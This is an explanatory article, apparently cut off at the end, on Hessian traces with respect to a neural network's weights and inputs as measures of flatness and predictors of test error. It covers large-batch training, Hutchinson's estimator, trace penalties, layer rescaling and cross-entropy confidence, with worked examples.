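# Hessian traces with respect to inputs and weights as measures of a neural network's smoothness and test error

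## Training error, test error and the Hessian of a loss

The Hessian of a function is the matrix of its second derivatives, and the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. A neural network's loss measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. The loss depends on both the network's inputs and its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, so it has a Hessian with respect to each. The trace of each Hessian measures how strongly the loss curves as those inputs or weights change. Since the 1990s, researchers have used both kinds of curvature to judge how smooth a network's learned function is and to estimate its error on new data from the training data alone.

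### Networks, losses and training

A neural network is a function f(x, w) of an input x and a list of weights w. The input might be the pixels of an image or the last five values of a time series. A small network computes f(x, w) = W₂φ(W₁x). It multiplies the input by a matrix of weights W₁, applies a nonlinear function φ to every entry of the result, and multiplies by another matrix W₂. A common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Deeper networks repeat these steps with more weight matrices.

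The loss on a single example compares f(x, w) with the correct answer y. In regression, where the answer is a number, a standard loss is half the squared error, ½(f(x, w) − y)². A prediction of 5 when the answer is 3 gives a loss of 2. Some papers omit the half, which doubles the loss and its second derivatives. In classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the right class a low probability. The training loss is the average over the n training examples.

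Training lowers this average by stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. At each step the computer draws a random batch of B examples, works out the gradient g of the batch's average loss (the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest) and moves the weights the other way:

w ← w − ηg

The step size η is the learning rate, and B is the batch size. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gives 32 to 512 examples as the typical range for B. A batch gives a noisy estimate of the full gradient, and the noise in one step is proportional to η/√B, so going from 32 examples to 512 at the same learning rate cuts the noise to a quarter. The learning rate and the batch size therefore both affect where training ends up.

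A low training loss does not guarantee good predictions on new data. Neural networks have enough weights to fit any dataset, even one with random labels, as Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. A network that has memorised random labels has a training loss near zero but does no better than chance on new examples. This is the extreme case of overfitting, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning*) describes as a large gap between the fit on training data and on test data.

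### Test error and the generalisation gap

That difference is the generalisation gap: test loss minus training loss. Test error is the average loss, or the share of mistakes, on data that played no part in training. People often treat the two as interchangeable, and they are not. Take two networks for the same task:

| | Training loss | Test loss | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
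| Network B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

B has the smaller gap between training and test error, but A is the better one to use. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the more extreme example of an untrained network, whose gap is small because it performs about equally badly on training and test data.

Test loss and the generalization gap rank networks in the same order when the networks have the same training loss, since test loss is training loss plus the gap. This includes interpolating solutions, which fit every training example exactly and so have zero training loss. Much of the theory of flatness concerns that case, and much of the confusion comes from applying its conclusions to networks with different training losses.

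The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that some writers call the gap "generalization error", while Keskar and colleagues use "generalization gap" for a different quantity, the test accuracy that a network loses when its trainer switches from small batches to large ones. Strictly, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out, the gap is the difference between training loss and the expected loss over the whole population of possible data. A finite test set only estimates that expected loss, so it may rank two networks in the wrong order when they differ by a fraction of a percentage point.

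### Gradient, Hessian, eigenvalues and trace

A function of two variables is enough to define everything. Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent* uses the valley

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁² + 2x₂²

which has its lowest point at the origin. The gradient is the list of first derivatives, (0.2x₁, 4x₂). At the point (−5, −2) it equals (−1, −8), so the surface is much steeper along x₂ than along x₁. The Hessian collects the second derivatives. Here it has 0.2 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the slope along one coordinate does not depend on the other.

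The off-diagonal entries of a Hessian are usually not zero. For example, the Hessian of x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² has 2s on the diagonal and 1s off it. The function's curvature is 3 along the direction (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). These curvatures are the Hessian's eigenvalues, and the two perpendicular directions are its eigenvectors, which the matrix only multiplies by a number. The eigenvalues add up to 4, as do the diagonal entries. The two sums are equal for every square matrix, so the trace measures total curvature whatever coordinates are used.

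Back in the valley, the eigenvalues are 0.2 and 4, and the trace is 4.2. Start at the minimum and move a distance of 0.1. Along x₁ the function rises by 0.001, and along x₂ by 0.02. Now shift both coordinates at once by independent random amounts with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The average rise is 0.021, which is half the variance of the shift (0.01) times the trace. The general rule comes from the second-order approximation

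f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + g·ε + ½εᵀHε

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. If the entries of ε are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the gradient term averages to zero, the off-diagonal terms average to zero, and ½σ² times the trace is left. The top eigenvalue, by contrast, gives the worst case over all shifts of a fixed length, a distinction that *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) also draws. One very steep direction among a million flat ones gives a large top eigenvalue and possibly a modest trace.

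A surface can have a Hessian trace near zero without being flat. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example x² − y², a saddle with curvature 2 along x and −2 along y, which sum to a trace of zero. This cancellation cannot happen at a minimum, where no eigenvalue is negative.

Curvature also limits the learning rate. Each step of gradient descent in the valley multiplies x₂ by 1 − 4η, so any η above 0.5 makes x₂ oscillate with growing amplitude. In general the limit is 2 divided by the top eigenvalue, so a large learning rate prevents training from settling in sharp minima. Dive into Deep Learning demonstrates this on f(x) = x cos(0.15πx), which has a deep minimum at x = 7.27 with curvature 1.81 and a shallow one at x = −1.83 with curvature 0.98. Gradient descent from x = 10 settles in the deep minimum when η = 0.5. With η = 2 it can settle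 only where the curvature is below 1, and it ends up in the shallow minimum, which is flatter but has a higher loss.

### The same loss, two sets of variables

The curvature of a loss with respect to a network's weights can differ from its curvature with respect to the inputs, even on a single example. For instance, the network f(x, w) = wx has one input and one weight. With the loss ½(wx − y)², the second derivative of the loss is x² with respect to the weight and w² with respect to the input. If x = 2, y = 6 and w = 3, the prediction is exactly right, the weight curvature is 4 and the input curvature is 9. Raising the weight by 0.1 gives a prediction of 6.2 and a loss of 0.02, while raising the input by 0.1 gives a prediction of 6.3 and a loss of 0.045.

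The two Hessians also differ greatly in size. One network in Keskar and colleagues' experiments has 784 input pixels, five layers of 512 units and ten outputs, which gives it about 1.46 million connection weights. Its weight Hessian has some two trillion entries, while its input Hessian has about 615,000. There is a separate input Hessian for every example, so researchers average the trace over the examples.

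The two traces also measure different things. A small weight trace at a minimum means that many nearby settings of the weights fit the training data almost equally well. A small input trace, for a network that fits its data, means that the loss hardly changes when an input shifts a little. The input trace is more obviously relevant to new data, since a new example may resemble a training example with some noise added, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. But new examples are rarely tiny random shifts of old ones, and the right answer may change with the input. Linking low curvature to low test error therefore requires a further argument for both traces.

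### Flat minima, noise and large batches

For the weights, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made an early argument of this kind in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and a longer journal paper, *Flat Minima* (1997). They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Weights in such a region can be specified less precisely, so they take fewer bits to describe. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1, and each bit halves the interval that contains it. If any value within 0.25 of the weight will do, at most three bits are needed, but if the tolerance is 0.001, it can take eleven. By the principle of minimum description length, a network with a shorter description should overfit less.

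Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training algorithm that searches for flat minima and tested it on a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where the lowest possible error rate is 9.27 per cent. Ten networks trained the ordinary way had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, compared with 0.00 to 0.25 for ten networks trained with the new algorithm. The improvement is striking, but the problem is tiny. The algorithm also switched off all but one hidden unit, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from flatness and how much from the smaller network.

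Research on noise in physical circuits led to similar measures. Such circuits store weights imprecisely and receive noisy inputs, and engineers wanted to know how much this would reduce accuracy. Bernier, Ortega and colleagues (1999), in *A New Measurement of Noise Immunity and Generalization Ability for MLPs*, defined "mean squared sensitivity" as the growth in a network's squared error under input noise. They proposed using it to choose among networks with similar training error, for which the gap between training and test error gives the same ranking as test error. A follow-up, *A Quantitative Study of Fault Tolerance, Noise Immunity, and Generalization Ability of MLPs* (2001), treated disturbances of weights and inputs together. By the averaging rule above, such sensitivities reduce to second derivatives. Borovykh, Oosterlee and Bohté (2019) make this link in *Generalization in fully-connected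 neural networks for time series forecasting* and measure both traces.

Keskar and colleagues renewed interest in flatness in deep learning. They trained six networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), speech (TIMIT) and small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR). They trained each network five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of a tenth of the training set, using Adam, a variant of SGD. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in training loss within a tiny box around the final weights, as a percentage of one plus the loss at those weights.

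| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
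| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

In every row the large batch gives a sharper minimum and a lower test accuracy. Keskar and colleagues attribute this to the noise of small batches, which they say pushes the weights out of narrow basins and leaves them in wide ones. But sharper minima don't always have lower accuracy when we compare different rows. On CIFAR-10 the deep network trained with large batches is about thirty times sharper than the shallow network trained with small batches, and seven points more accurate. Their attempted remedy gave a similar result. When they also trained on randomly rotated and shifted images, the deep CIFAR-100 network trained with large batches reached 65.88 per cent test accuracy, against 63.05 for small batches, while its sharpness was still 271. Their measure is also closer to the top eigenvalue than to the trace, since they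 found that the loss rises steeply along only about 5 per cent of directions.

Later work weakened the case further. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes evidence that large batches reduce accuracy because they allow fewer weight updates, and that more updates can restore it. With an adjusted learning rate, researchers have used batches of up to 8,192 images on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without losing accuracy. Fan and colleagues find that flatter minima go with higher test accuracy when they vary batch size. When they vary the amount of training data instead, the relation reverses, and networks trained on larger datasets are more accurate but sit in sharper minima, as measured on the small dataset's loss.

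### Can a number from the training data rank networks?

All this leaves a question that one can test: given a set of networks for the same task, can a number computed on the training data put them in order of test error? The usual yardstick is a rank correlation. Spearman's version ranks the m networks by each quantity, takes the difference d between each network's two ranks, and computes

1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

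Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose four networks have test errors of 10, 12, 15 and 19 per cent and weight traces of 40, 55, 90 and 70. Ranking them by trace instead of test error swaps the last two networks, so the sum of squared rank differences, Σd², is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. Replacing the trace of 90 with 9,000 would leave the correlation at 0.8, because it depends only on the order of the values.

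Measuring loss on held-back data is already a good way to rank networks, so a measure computed from the training data is most useful where that method fails. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, studied such cases in biology, where the data a network encounters in use differ from the data available to hold back. They trained pools of 48 networks per task. On tasks about properties of molecules, the rank correlation between held-back loss and loss in use was 0.44 to 0.77. On two protein tasks it was 0.01 and −0.10, so held-back loss was almost no help in choosing a network.

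Choosing a network by its curvature did not help. On one of the protein tasks, predicting how mutations affect an amylase enzyme, the network with the smallest top Hessian eigenvalue was dead in all 20 repetitions of the experiment, meaning it gave practically the same prediction for every protein. Such a network is flat because changing most of its weights has no effect on its predictions. Its squared error was low, since predicting the training average on that task scored 1.145, against 2.54 for the network chosen using held-out data, but its predictions carried no information about which variant was better.

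## The trace of the weight Hessian

The weight trace adds up the second derivatives of the training loss L with respect to each of the network's D weights:

tr H = ∂²L/∂w₁² + … + ∂²L/∂w_D²

By the averaging rule for random shifts, adding independent Gaussian noise of small variance s² to every weight raises the training loss on average by

E[L(w + noise)] − L(w) ≈ ½s² tr H

The odd-order terms average to zero, so the rule holds at any weights, not just at a minimum, and its error shrinks like s⁴ as s goes to zero.

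The change in loss from a single draw of noise can differ from the average change. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) plots the change for many draws. At a noise scale s of 0.001 the changes scatter around zero, and at 0.01 almost all of them are positive. The gradient term can have either sign and is proportional to s, while the curvature term is proportional to s². Curvature therefore dominates once s is well above 2|g|/tr H, where |g| is the length of the gradient.

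The average rise in loss can be computed exactly for a network with two weights, f(x) = awx. With one training point, x = 1, y = 1, the loss is ½(aw − 1)², and any a and w whose product is 1 fit the point. The second derivative of the loss is w² with respect to a and a² with respect to w, so the trace is 2 at a = w = 1. If independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation s is added to each weight there, the rule gives an average rise of s². The exact value is s² + ½s⁴, which is 0.01005 instead of 0.01 for s = 0.1, and 0.281 instead of 0.25 for s = 0.5.

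The mixed derivative is 2aw − 1, which is also 1 at this minimum, so all four entries of the Hessian equal 1. Its eigenvalues are 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). The second eigenvalue is 0 because raising a and lowering w by the same small amount leaves their product almost unchanged.

### Squared gradients and residuals

Write r for the residual f − y, the amount by which a prediction misses. The derivative of ½r² with respect to the weights is r∇f, where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. Differentiating again with the product rule, and averaging over the n training examples, gives

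H = (1/n) Σ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σ rᵢ∇²fᵢ

The squared-gradient part, which the literature calls the Gauss-Newton matrix, has no negative eigenvalues. The residual part can have eigenvalues of either sign. The diagonal of ∇f∇fᵀ holds the squared derivatives of f, so

tr H = (1/n) Σ |∇fᵢ|² + (1/n) Σ rᵢ tr ∇²fᵢ

At an interpolating solution every residual is zero, so the weight trace equals the mean squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. In the two-weight network, the gradient is ∇f = (w, a) = (1, 1), and its squared length is 2, as before.

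Real networks only come close to interpolation. *TPV* (2025) bounds the size of the residual part by the average of |rᵢ| times the size of ∇²fᵢ, so this part shrinks with the residuals. *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks* (Sankar, Khasbage and colleagues, 2020) computed both parts layer by layer for several image classifiers. Most eigenvalues of the residual part were close to zero, and the squared-gradient part had almost the same spectrum as the full Hessian. These networks used cross-entropy, for which the split has the same form. The predicted probabilities minus the correct ones replace the residuals, and the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs weight the squared gradients.

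Before the network fits its data, the residual part can change the Hessian's eigenvalues, though often not its trace. At a = 1, w = 2, the two-weight network has a residual of 1, and the squared-gradient part has eigenvalues 5 and 0. Adding the residual part changes them to 5.85 and −0.85, which introduces a direction of negative curvature but leaves the trace at 5.

Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) point out in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* that the output of a plain ReLU network is piecewise linear in any single weight, so the diagonal of ∇²f is zero wherever it exists. With squared loss, the trace that software computes for these networks is therefore the mean squared length of the output's gradient throughout training, not only at the end.

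The exception is the kinks, where a unit switches on or off. If the output is ReLU(w), with w = −0.01 and a target of −1, the loss is 0.5 and all its derivatives are zero, yet increasing w by 0.1 raises the loss to 0.594. The trace at a point doesn't reflect a nearby kink, but moderate noise can cross it. Dauphin and colleagues describe the second derivative of the ReLU as a spike at zero. Smooth alternatives such as the GELU, a rounded version of the ReLU, spread that spike out, so the residual part contributes to the trace in networks that use them.

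### Average rise and worst-case rise

Because the trace reflects the average shift and the top eigenvalue the worst one, the two can rank minima in opposite orders. Suppose two networks, each with 1,000 weights, sit at minima with these spectra:

| | Minimum A | Minimum B |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | one of 100, 999 of 0 | 1,000 of 0.5 |
| Weight trace | 100 | 500 |
| Top eigenvalue | 100 | 0.5 |
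| Average rise in loss, noise with s = 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Largest rise in loss, shifts of length 0.316 | 5 | 0.025 |

The noise has a typical length of 0.316 (0.01 × √1000), so the last two rows compare shifts of the same size. B is five times sharper than A by the trace, but A is 200 times sharper than B by the top eigenvalue. In 1,000 dimensions, a random shift almost never lines up with A's one steep direction.

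At a minimum of the loss, the top eigenvalue lies between tr H / D and tr H, which is a very wide range. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, narrow it by also using the trace of H². The two traces give the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the eigenvalues, and the top eigenvalue is at most μ + √(D − 1)σ. For minima A and B this bound gives exactly 100 and 0.5. Omae and colleagues consider the top eigenvalue more important for generalisation than the trace, but the trace more accessible.

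Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights w, rather than the loss L(w) itself. In practice, it takes a step of length ρ up the gradient, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update w. For small ρ, the worst-case rise in loss at a minimum is about ½ρ² times the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, so one would expect SAM to favour minima like B.

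*How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) shows that the worst-case and average rises in loss favour different minima when computed on the whole training set, but the same minima when computed one example at a time. This is because, at an interpolating solution, each example contributes the matrix ∇f∇fᵀ to the Hessian. Its only nonzero eigenvalue, |∇f|², is both its top eigenvalue and its trace. The average of |∇f|² over the examples is the trace of the full loss's weight Hessian. So SAM with very small batches is closer to a trace penalty than its worst-case definition suggests.

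### Noise that is not small

All the measures so far describe an infinitely small neighbourhood. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, define a finite-scale trace, which keeps the noise at a chosen size:

tr_fs(w; σ) = E[L(w + σ|w|δ) − L(w)] / σ²

Here δ holds one standard normal number per weight, and |w| scales each number by the absolute value of its weight. At σ = 0.5, a typical weight moves by half its size. Averaging the loss over repeated draws of the noise estimates the expectation without computing second derivatives.

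This number can't be compared directly with the weight trace, because it tends to half a trace as σ goes to zero, and that trace is of a Hessian with each entry multiplied by the sizes of the two corresponding weights. This scaling keeps the measure from changing when layers are rescaled. The unscaled weight trace does change. At a = 10 and w = 0.1, the two-weight network computes the same function as at a = w = 1, but its weight trace is 100.01. At a = w = 1 the scaling has no effect, and the finite-scale trace is 1 + ½σ².

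The Hessian's eigenvalues at a minimum don't determine how sharp the loss is at a finite scale. For example, the single-weight losses 0.25(w − 1)² and (w − 1)⁴ both have a minimum at w = 1. The quadratic has a trace of 0.5 there and the quartic a trace of 0, so the quartic is flatter by this measure. But the finite-scale trace of the quadratic is 0.25 at every noise scale σ, while that of the quartic is 3σ², which is 0.75 at σ = 0.5. The quartic is therefore sharper for any σ above about 0.29. Quartic growth also occurs in networks. The loss of the two-weight network rises as ½t⁴ when its weights change by t and −t, along the flat direction (1, −1).

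### The Hutchinson estimator

Computing the diagonal of the Hessian one entry at a time takes a separate differentiation for every weight, which is hopeless for a network with millions of them. Hutchinson's method, from 1989, estimates the sum of the diagonal without computing any single entry:

1. Draw a vector z with one entry per weight, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss by backpropagation.
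3. Take the dot product g·z, which is a single number.
4. Backpropagate through that number. Since z does not depend on the weights, the result is the vector Hz.
5. Take the dot product z·Hz.
6. Repeat with m fresh vectors and average the results.

z·Hz is the sum of zᵢzⱼHᵢⱼ over all pairs of weights. Each diagonal term equals Hᵢᵢ because zᵢ² is always 1, and the off-diagonal terms average to zero, as they do for random shifts. In the two-weight network at a = w = 1, z·Hz is 4 for the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and 0 for the other two, so its average is 2.

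Each draw takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient because of the two backward passes in steps 2 and 4, but it doesn't require storing the Hessian. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2024) also tests a version without Hessian-vector products, which moves the weights along a random direction, evaluates the loss at 50 points and fits a parabola. This version converges about as fast, but the user has to pick an interval in which the loss is quadratic.

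The accuracy of the estimate depends on the matrix. With random signs, the variance of the average is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, divided by m. With Gaussian vectors, which Sankar and colleagues use, it is 2 tr(H²)/m, which is at least as large. At a minimum of the loss, the relative standard error is therefore at most √(2/m), which is 20 per cent for 50 draws and about 6 per cent for 500. With Gaussian vectors, a spectrum like A's reaches that limit, while for B's spectrum the error is 4.5 per cent after one draw.

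Away from a minimum there is no such guarantee, since positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel. Böttcher and Wheeler construct a saddle with 500 curvatures of +1, 500 of −1 and one of 0, whose true trace is 0. With Gaussian vectors, some estimates were still off by more than 20 after a few dozen draws, and it took between 1,000 and 10,000 draws to keep the error below about 2 to 4. Random signs would give 0 on the first draw, but only because this Hessian is diagonal. Trained networks are less extreme. For a 56-layer image classifier with 855,770 weights and 100 per cent training accuracy, they found a largest eigenvalue of 5,007.9 and a smallest of −16.4, which is still a saddle, strictly speaking.

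### An exact formula for the last layer

For one part of a network no estimate is necessary. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, consider convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. In many of them the last convolutional layer has one filter per class, and the network averages each filter's responses over the whole image and turns the averages into class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Let φ be the average of all the input patches that the filters pass over. Each class score is then the dot product of a filter with φ, which is linear in the weights. The residual part of the Hessian is exactly zero, and with cross-entropy loss the trace for one image is

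tr H = |φ|² Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

With two classes at probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and |φ|² = 4, the trace is 0.72. For a batch of images one averages.

Taleghani and colleagues timed the formula on a single layer with random inputs. With 150 inputs and 140 filters, it took 0.023 seconds and matched the value from automatic differentiation to about one part in a million. Automatic differentiation took 1.4 seconds. Hutchinson's method with 500 draws took 3.3 seconds and was off by 0.009 on a trace of 6.747. An error of about 0.1 per cent would rarely change the ranking of two networks, so the formula's advantage over Hutchinson's method is mostly speed. The timings do not carry over to whole networks, because the test layer is small enough for exact differentiation and the formula has no counterpart for them. Taleghani and colleagues list extending the formula to inner layers as an open problem.

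Under cross-entropy, the trace also has the weakness that its formula does not include the correct label. The factor Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) depends only on how confident the network is. With ten classes, it is 0.9 when all are equally likely and 0.02 when one class has probability 0.99 and the rest share the remainder. Training that only raises confidence from the first case to the second therefore cuts the last-layer trace 45-fold with no change in φ, and a network that is confidently wrong has as small a trace as one that is confidently right. Taleghani and colleagues acknowledge that confidence can dominate curvature in this layer, citing work on adversarial examples.

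### Penalising the trace during training

If flat minima are good, one can seek them by minimising L + λ tr H, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Yu and Lin (2023), in *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Estimators of Hessian Trace*, do this with Hutchinson's estimator at every training step. A faster version sets most entries of z to zero, so that each step penalises only a few randomly chosen weights. With a single draw, it lengthened training by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. They justify the penalty partly by a bound on test loss that contains a Hessian trace, but the bound covers only linear models, and they extend it to deep networks by analogy.

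The table gives the penalty's best result on each task, next to the baseline and the best competing method in the same comparison. Mixup trains on blends of two images, while label smoothing and the confidence penalty discourage extreme probabilities. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Task and network | Baseline | Trace penalty | Best competitor |
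|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (accuracy) | 94.00% | 95.59% | 95.39% (mixup) |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet (accuracy) | 74.61% | 80.31% | 79.38% (label smoothing) |
| WikiText-2, LSTM (perplexity) | 95.65 | 94.86 | 95.03 (label smoothing) |
| WikiText-2, GRU (perplexity) | 111.64 | 109.03 | 109.27 (confidence penalty) |

The gains over the baseline are real, but the lead over the best competitor is small, and on the LSTM it is smaller than the spread between runs. The result also depends on the set-up. Sankar and colleagues had earlier penalised the trace layer by layer, and Liu and colleagues report that this improved ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by only 0.02 points when applied to the whole network and 0.10 points when applied to the middle layers.

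Adding Gaussian noise to the weights at each step should be an even simpler trace penalty, because by the weight-noise rule the average noisy loss is L + ½s² tr H. But Dauphin and colleagues note that weight noise often fails to give the improvement that SAM gives. They also studied a penalty on the length of the loss gradient, which is closely related to SAM. Without the penalty, ResNet-50 image classifiers with ReLU and GELU units both reached 76.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. As the penalty's strength rose to 0.1, the GELU network's accuracy rose and the ReLU network's fell. Dauphin and colleagues attribute the difference to the residual part of the Hessian, which is mostly zero for ReLU units. Whether a curvature penalty helps therefore depends on details of the network that have little to do with how flat the final minimum is.

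Even if penalising the trace always reduced test error, that would not show that the trace predicts test error. A regulariser has to improve a given network when training lowers the penalised quantity, whereas a predictor has to rank many different networks correctly, including those trained without the penalty. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with weight decay, which penalises the squared length of the weight vector. It often improves test performance, yet layer rescaling can change that length greatly without changing any prediction.

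A trace penalty can lower test error within each architecture even when networks with smaller traces tend to have higher error across architectures. As a made-up example, suppose the penalty reduces one architecture's trace from 50 to 20 and its test error from 10 to 9 per cent, and reduces a second architecture's trace from 10 to 4 and its error from 14 to 13 per cent. Across the four networks, the rank correlation between trace and test error is −0.6, and the network with the smallest trace has the second-highest error.

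## Why the weight trace can change while predictions stay the same

Two networks that make the same predictions have the same test error, but their weight traces can differ by any factor. One reason is that many weight settings compute the same function. Another is that, under cross-entropy, a classifier can become more confident without changing any of its decisions.

### Rescaling the layers

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying the weights of one layer by α and dividing those of the next layer by α therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this rescaling to argue against most of the flatness measures then in use.

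Call the weights of the two layers θ₁ and θ₂. For every positive α,

L(θ₁, θ₂) = L(αθ₁, θ₂/α)

Differentiating both sides with respect to θ₁ brings out a factor of α on the right, so the gradient at the rescaled weights is the old gradient divided by α. For θ₂ it is the old gradient times α. Differentiating again gives the blocks of the new Hessian:

H₁₁ → H₁₁/α², H₂₂ → α²H₂₂, H₁₂ → H₁₂

If T₁ and T₂ are the traces of the two diagonal blocks, the weight trace becomes T₁/α² + α²T₂.

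In the two-weight network, with w as the first layer, a = w = 1 gives T₁ = T₂ = 1. Rescaling by α = 10 changes the weights to w = 10 and a = 0.1 and raises the trace T₁ + T₂ from 2 to 0.01 + 100 = 100.01. The network still computes the same function, but raising a by 0.1 increases the loss by 0.005 in the original network and by 0.5 in the rescaled one.

Since α can be arbitrarily large, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has copies with an arbitrarily large trace. But this kind of rescaling cannot reduce the trace, T₁/α² + α²T₂, below 2√(T₁T₂). For the two-weight network this bound is 2, so a = w = 1 is already the flattest copy. Dinh and colleagues' argument therefore shows that a good network can look sharp, but not that every bad network can look flat.

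Other measures also fail. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's criterion, the size of the region where the loss stays roughly constant, is infinite for every minimum of such a network. In the two-weight case, the loss is below 0.005 wherever aw lies between 0.9 and 1.1, which is an endless strip along a hyperbola with infinite area. The largest loss within a fixed distance, which is close to Keskar and colleagues' sharpness, depends on which rescaled copy is measured. Within a distance of 0.1, it is about 0.011 around a = w = 1 and at least 0.5 around the copy with a = 0.1, because a can reach zero there. The number of sharp directions is also unreliable, since rescaling a deep network can make many eigenvalues large at once.

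Dinh and colleagues also point out, more generally, that a network can be described by parameters other than its weights. Suppose a loss has two minima, at θ = 1 and θ = 8, both with curvature 1. If we write θ = η³ and treat η as the weight, the curvature at each minimum is multiplied by (3η²)², so it becomes 9 at the first and 144 at the second.

Some common layers let weights be rescaled without changing the network's predictions. Weight normalisation writes a weight vector as a length s times the direction of another vector v, so the length of v has no effect on the outputs. Multiplying v by a positive number c divides its share of the trace by c², which can make a minimum look flatter or sharper. Rescaling the weights before batch normalisation has a similar effect, because batch normalisation shifts and scales the signals entering a layer to a standard mean and spread.

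### Whether training reaches the sharp copies

The usual reply is that these copies do not arise in practice, because SGD runs that start from similar weights do not end up at such different scales. For plain layers, this has some mathematical support. Rescaling leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative of L(αθ₁, θ₂/α) with respect to α is zero. At α = 1 this gives θ₁·g₁ = θ₂·g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the two layers' gradients. Gradient descent with very small steps therefore changes |θ₁|² and |θ₂|² at the same rate, and their difference keeps its starting value. In the two-weight network, w² − a² is 0 at a = w = 1 and 99.99 at the copy, so such a run cannot reach the copy if both weights start near 1.

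Larger steps do not help gradient descent reach the copy. A step with learning rate η and residual r multiplies w² − a² by 1 − η²r², which makes the two layers more balanced as long as ηr is small. The copy's top Hessian eigenvalue is 100.01, so gradient descent can settle there only if the learning rate is below about 0.02.

The reply is weaker for the comparisons that people want to make, because networks in a collection often differ in starting scale, width, optimiser or weight decay, and any of these can change the balance between layers. Even a moderate rescaling can change how networks rank by trace. If the layers start out balanced, a factor of 1.1 raises the trace by less than 2 per cent, but a factor of 1.93 doubles it. If one layer already supplies nearly all of the trace, a factor of 1.1 changes it by about 20 per cent.

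To test whether networks differ in trace only because their weights are scaled differently, one could rescale each network to its flattest copy and check that the order by trace stays the same. The flattest copy is the rescaled version with the smallest trace that makes the same predictions. This check takes little computation, since the Hutchinson estimator gives each layer's share of the trace if one sums zᵢ(Hz)ᵢ over only that layer's weights. Networks with normalisation layers have no flattest copy, so one would have to fix the norm of their weights by convention.

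Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, answers Dinh and colleagues differently, noting that rescaling can also give the gradient almost any length or direction, yet gradient descent finds good networks. Granziol adds that in practice nobody changes the parameterisation during training. This is a fair point about optimisation, but I would not apply it to ranking networks by trace. Each step of gradient descent uses the gradient at a single point, whereas the ranking compares traces from different points, which may have different scales.

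### Confidence under cross-entropy

Granziol's own objection to flatness, which does not depend on rescaling, is that a classifier can become flatter just by becoming more confident. Take a classifier with one weight w that gives an input x the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) of belonging to class 1. At x = 1, the second derivative of its cross-entropy loss with respect to w is p(1 − p), which is also the weight trace. At w = 2, p is 0.881 and the trace is 0.105. At w = 10, p is 0.99995 and the trace is 0.000045. Both classifiers put every positive x in class 1 and every negative x in class 0, so they make the same mistakes on any test set, although the second is about 2,300 times flatter at x = 1.

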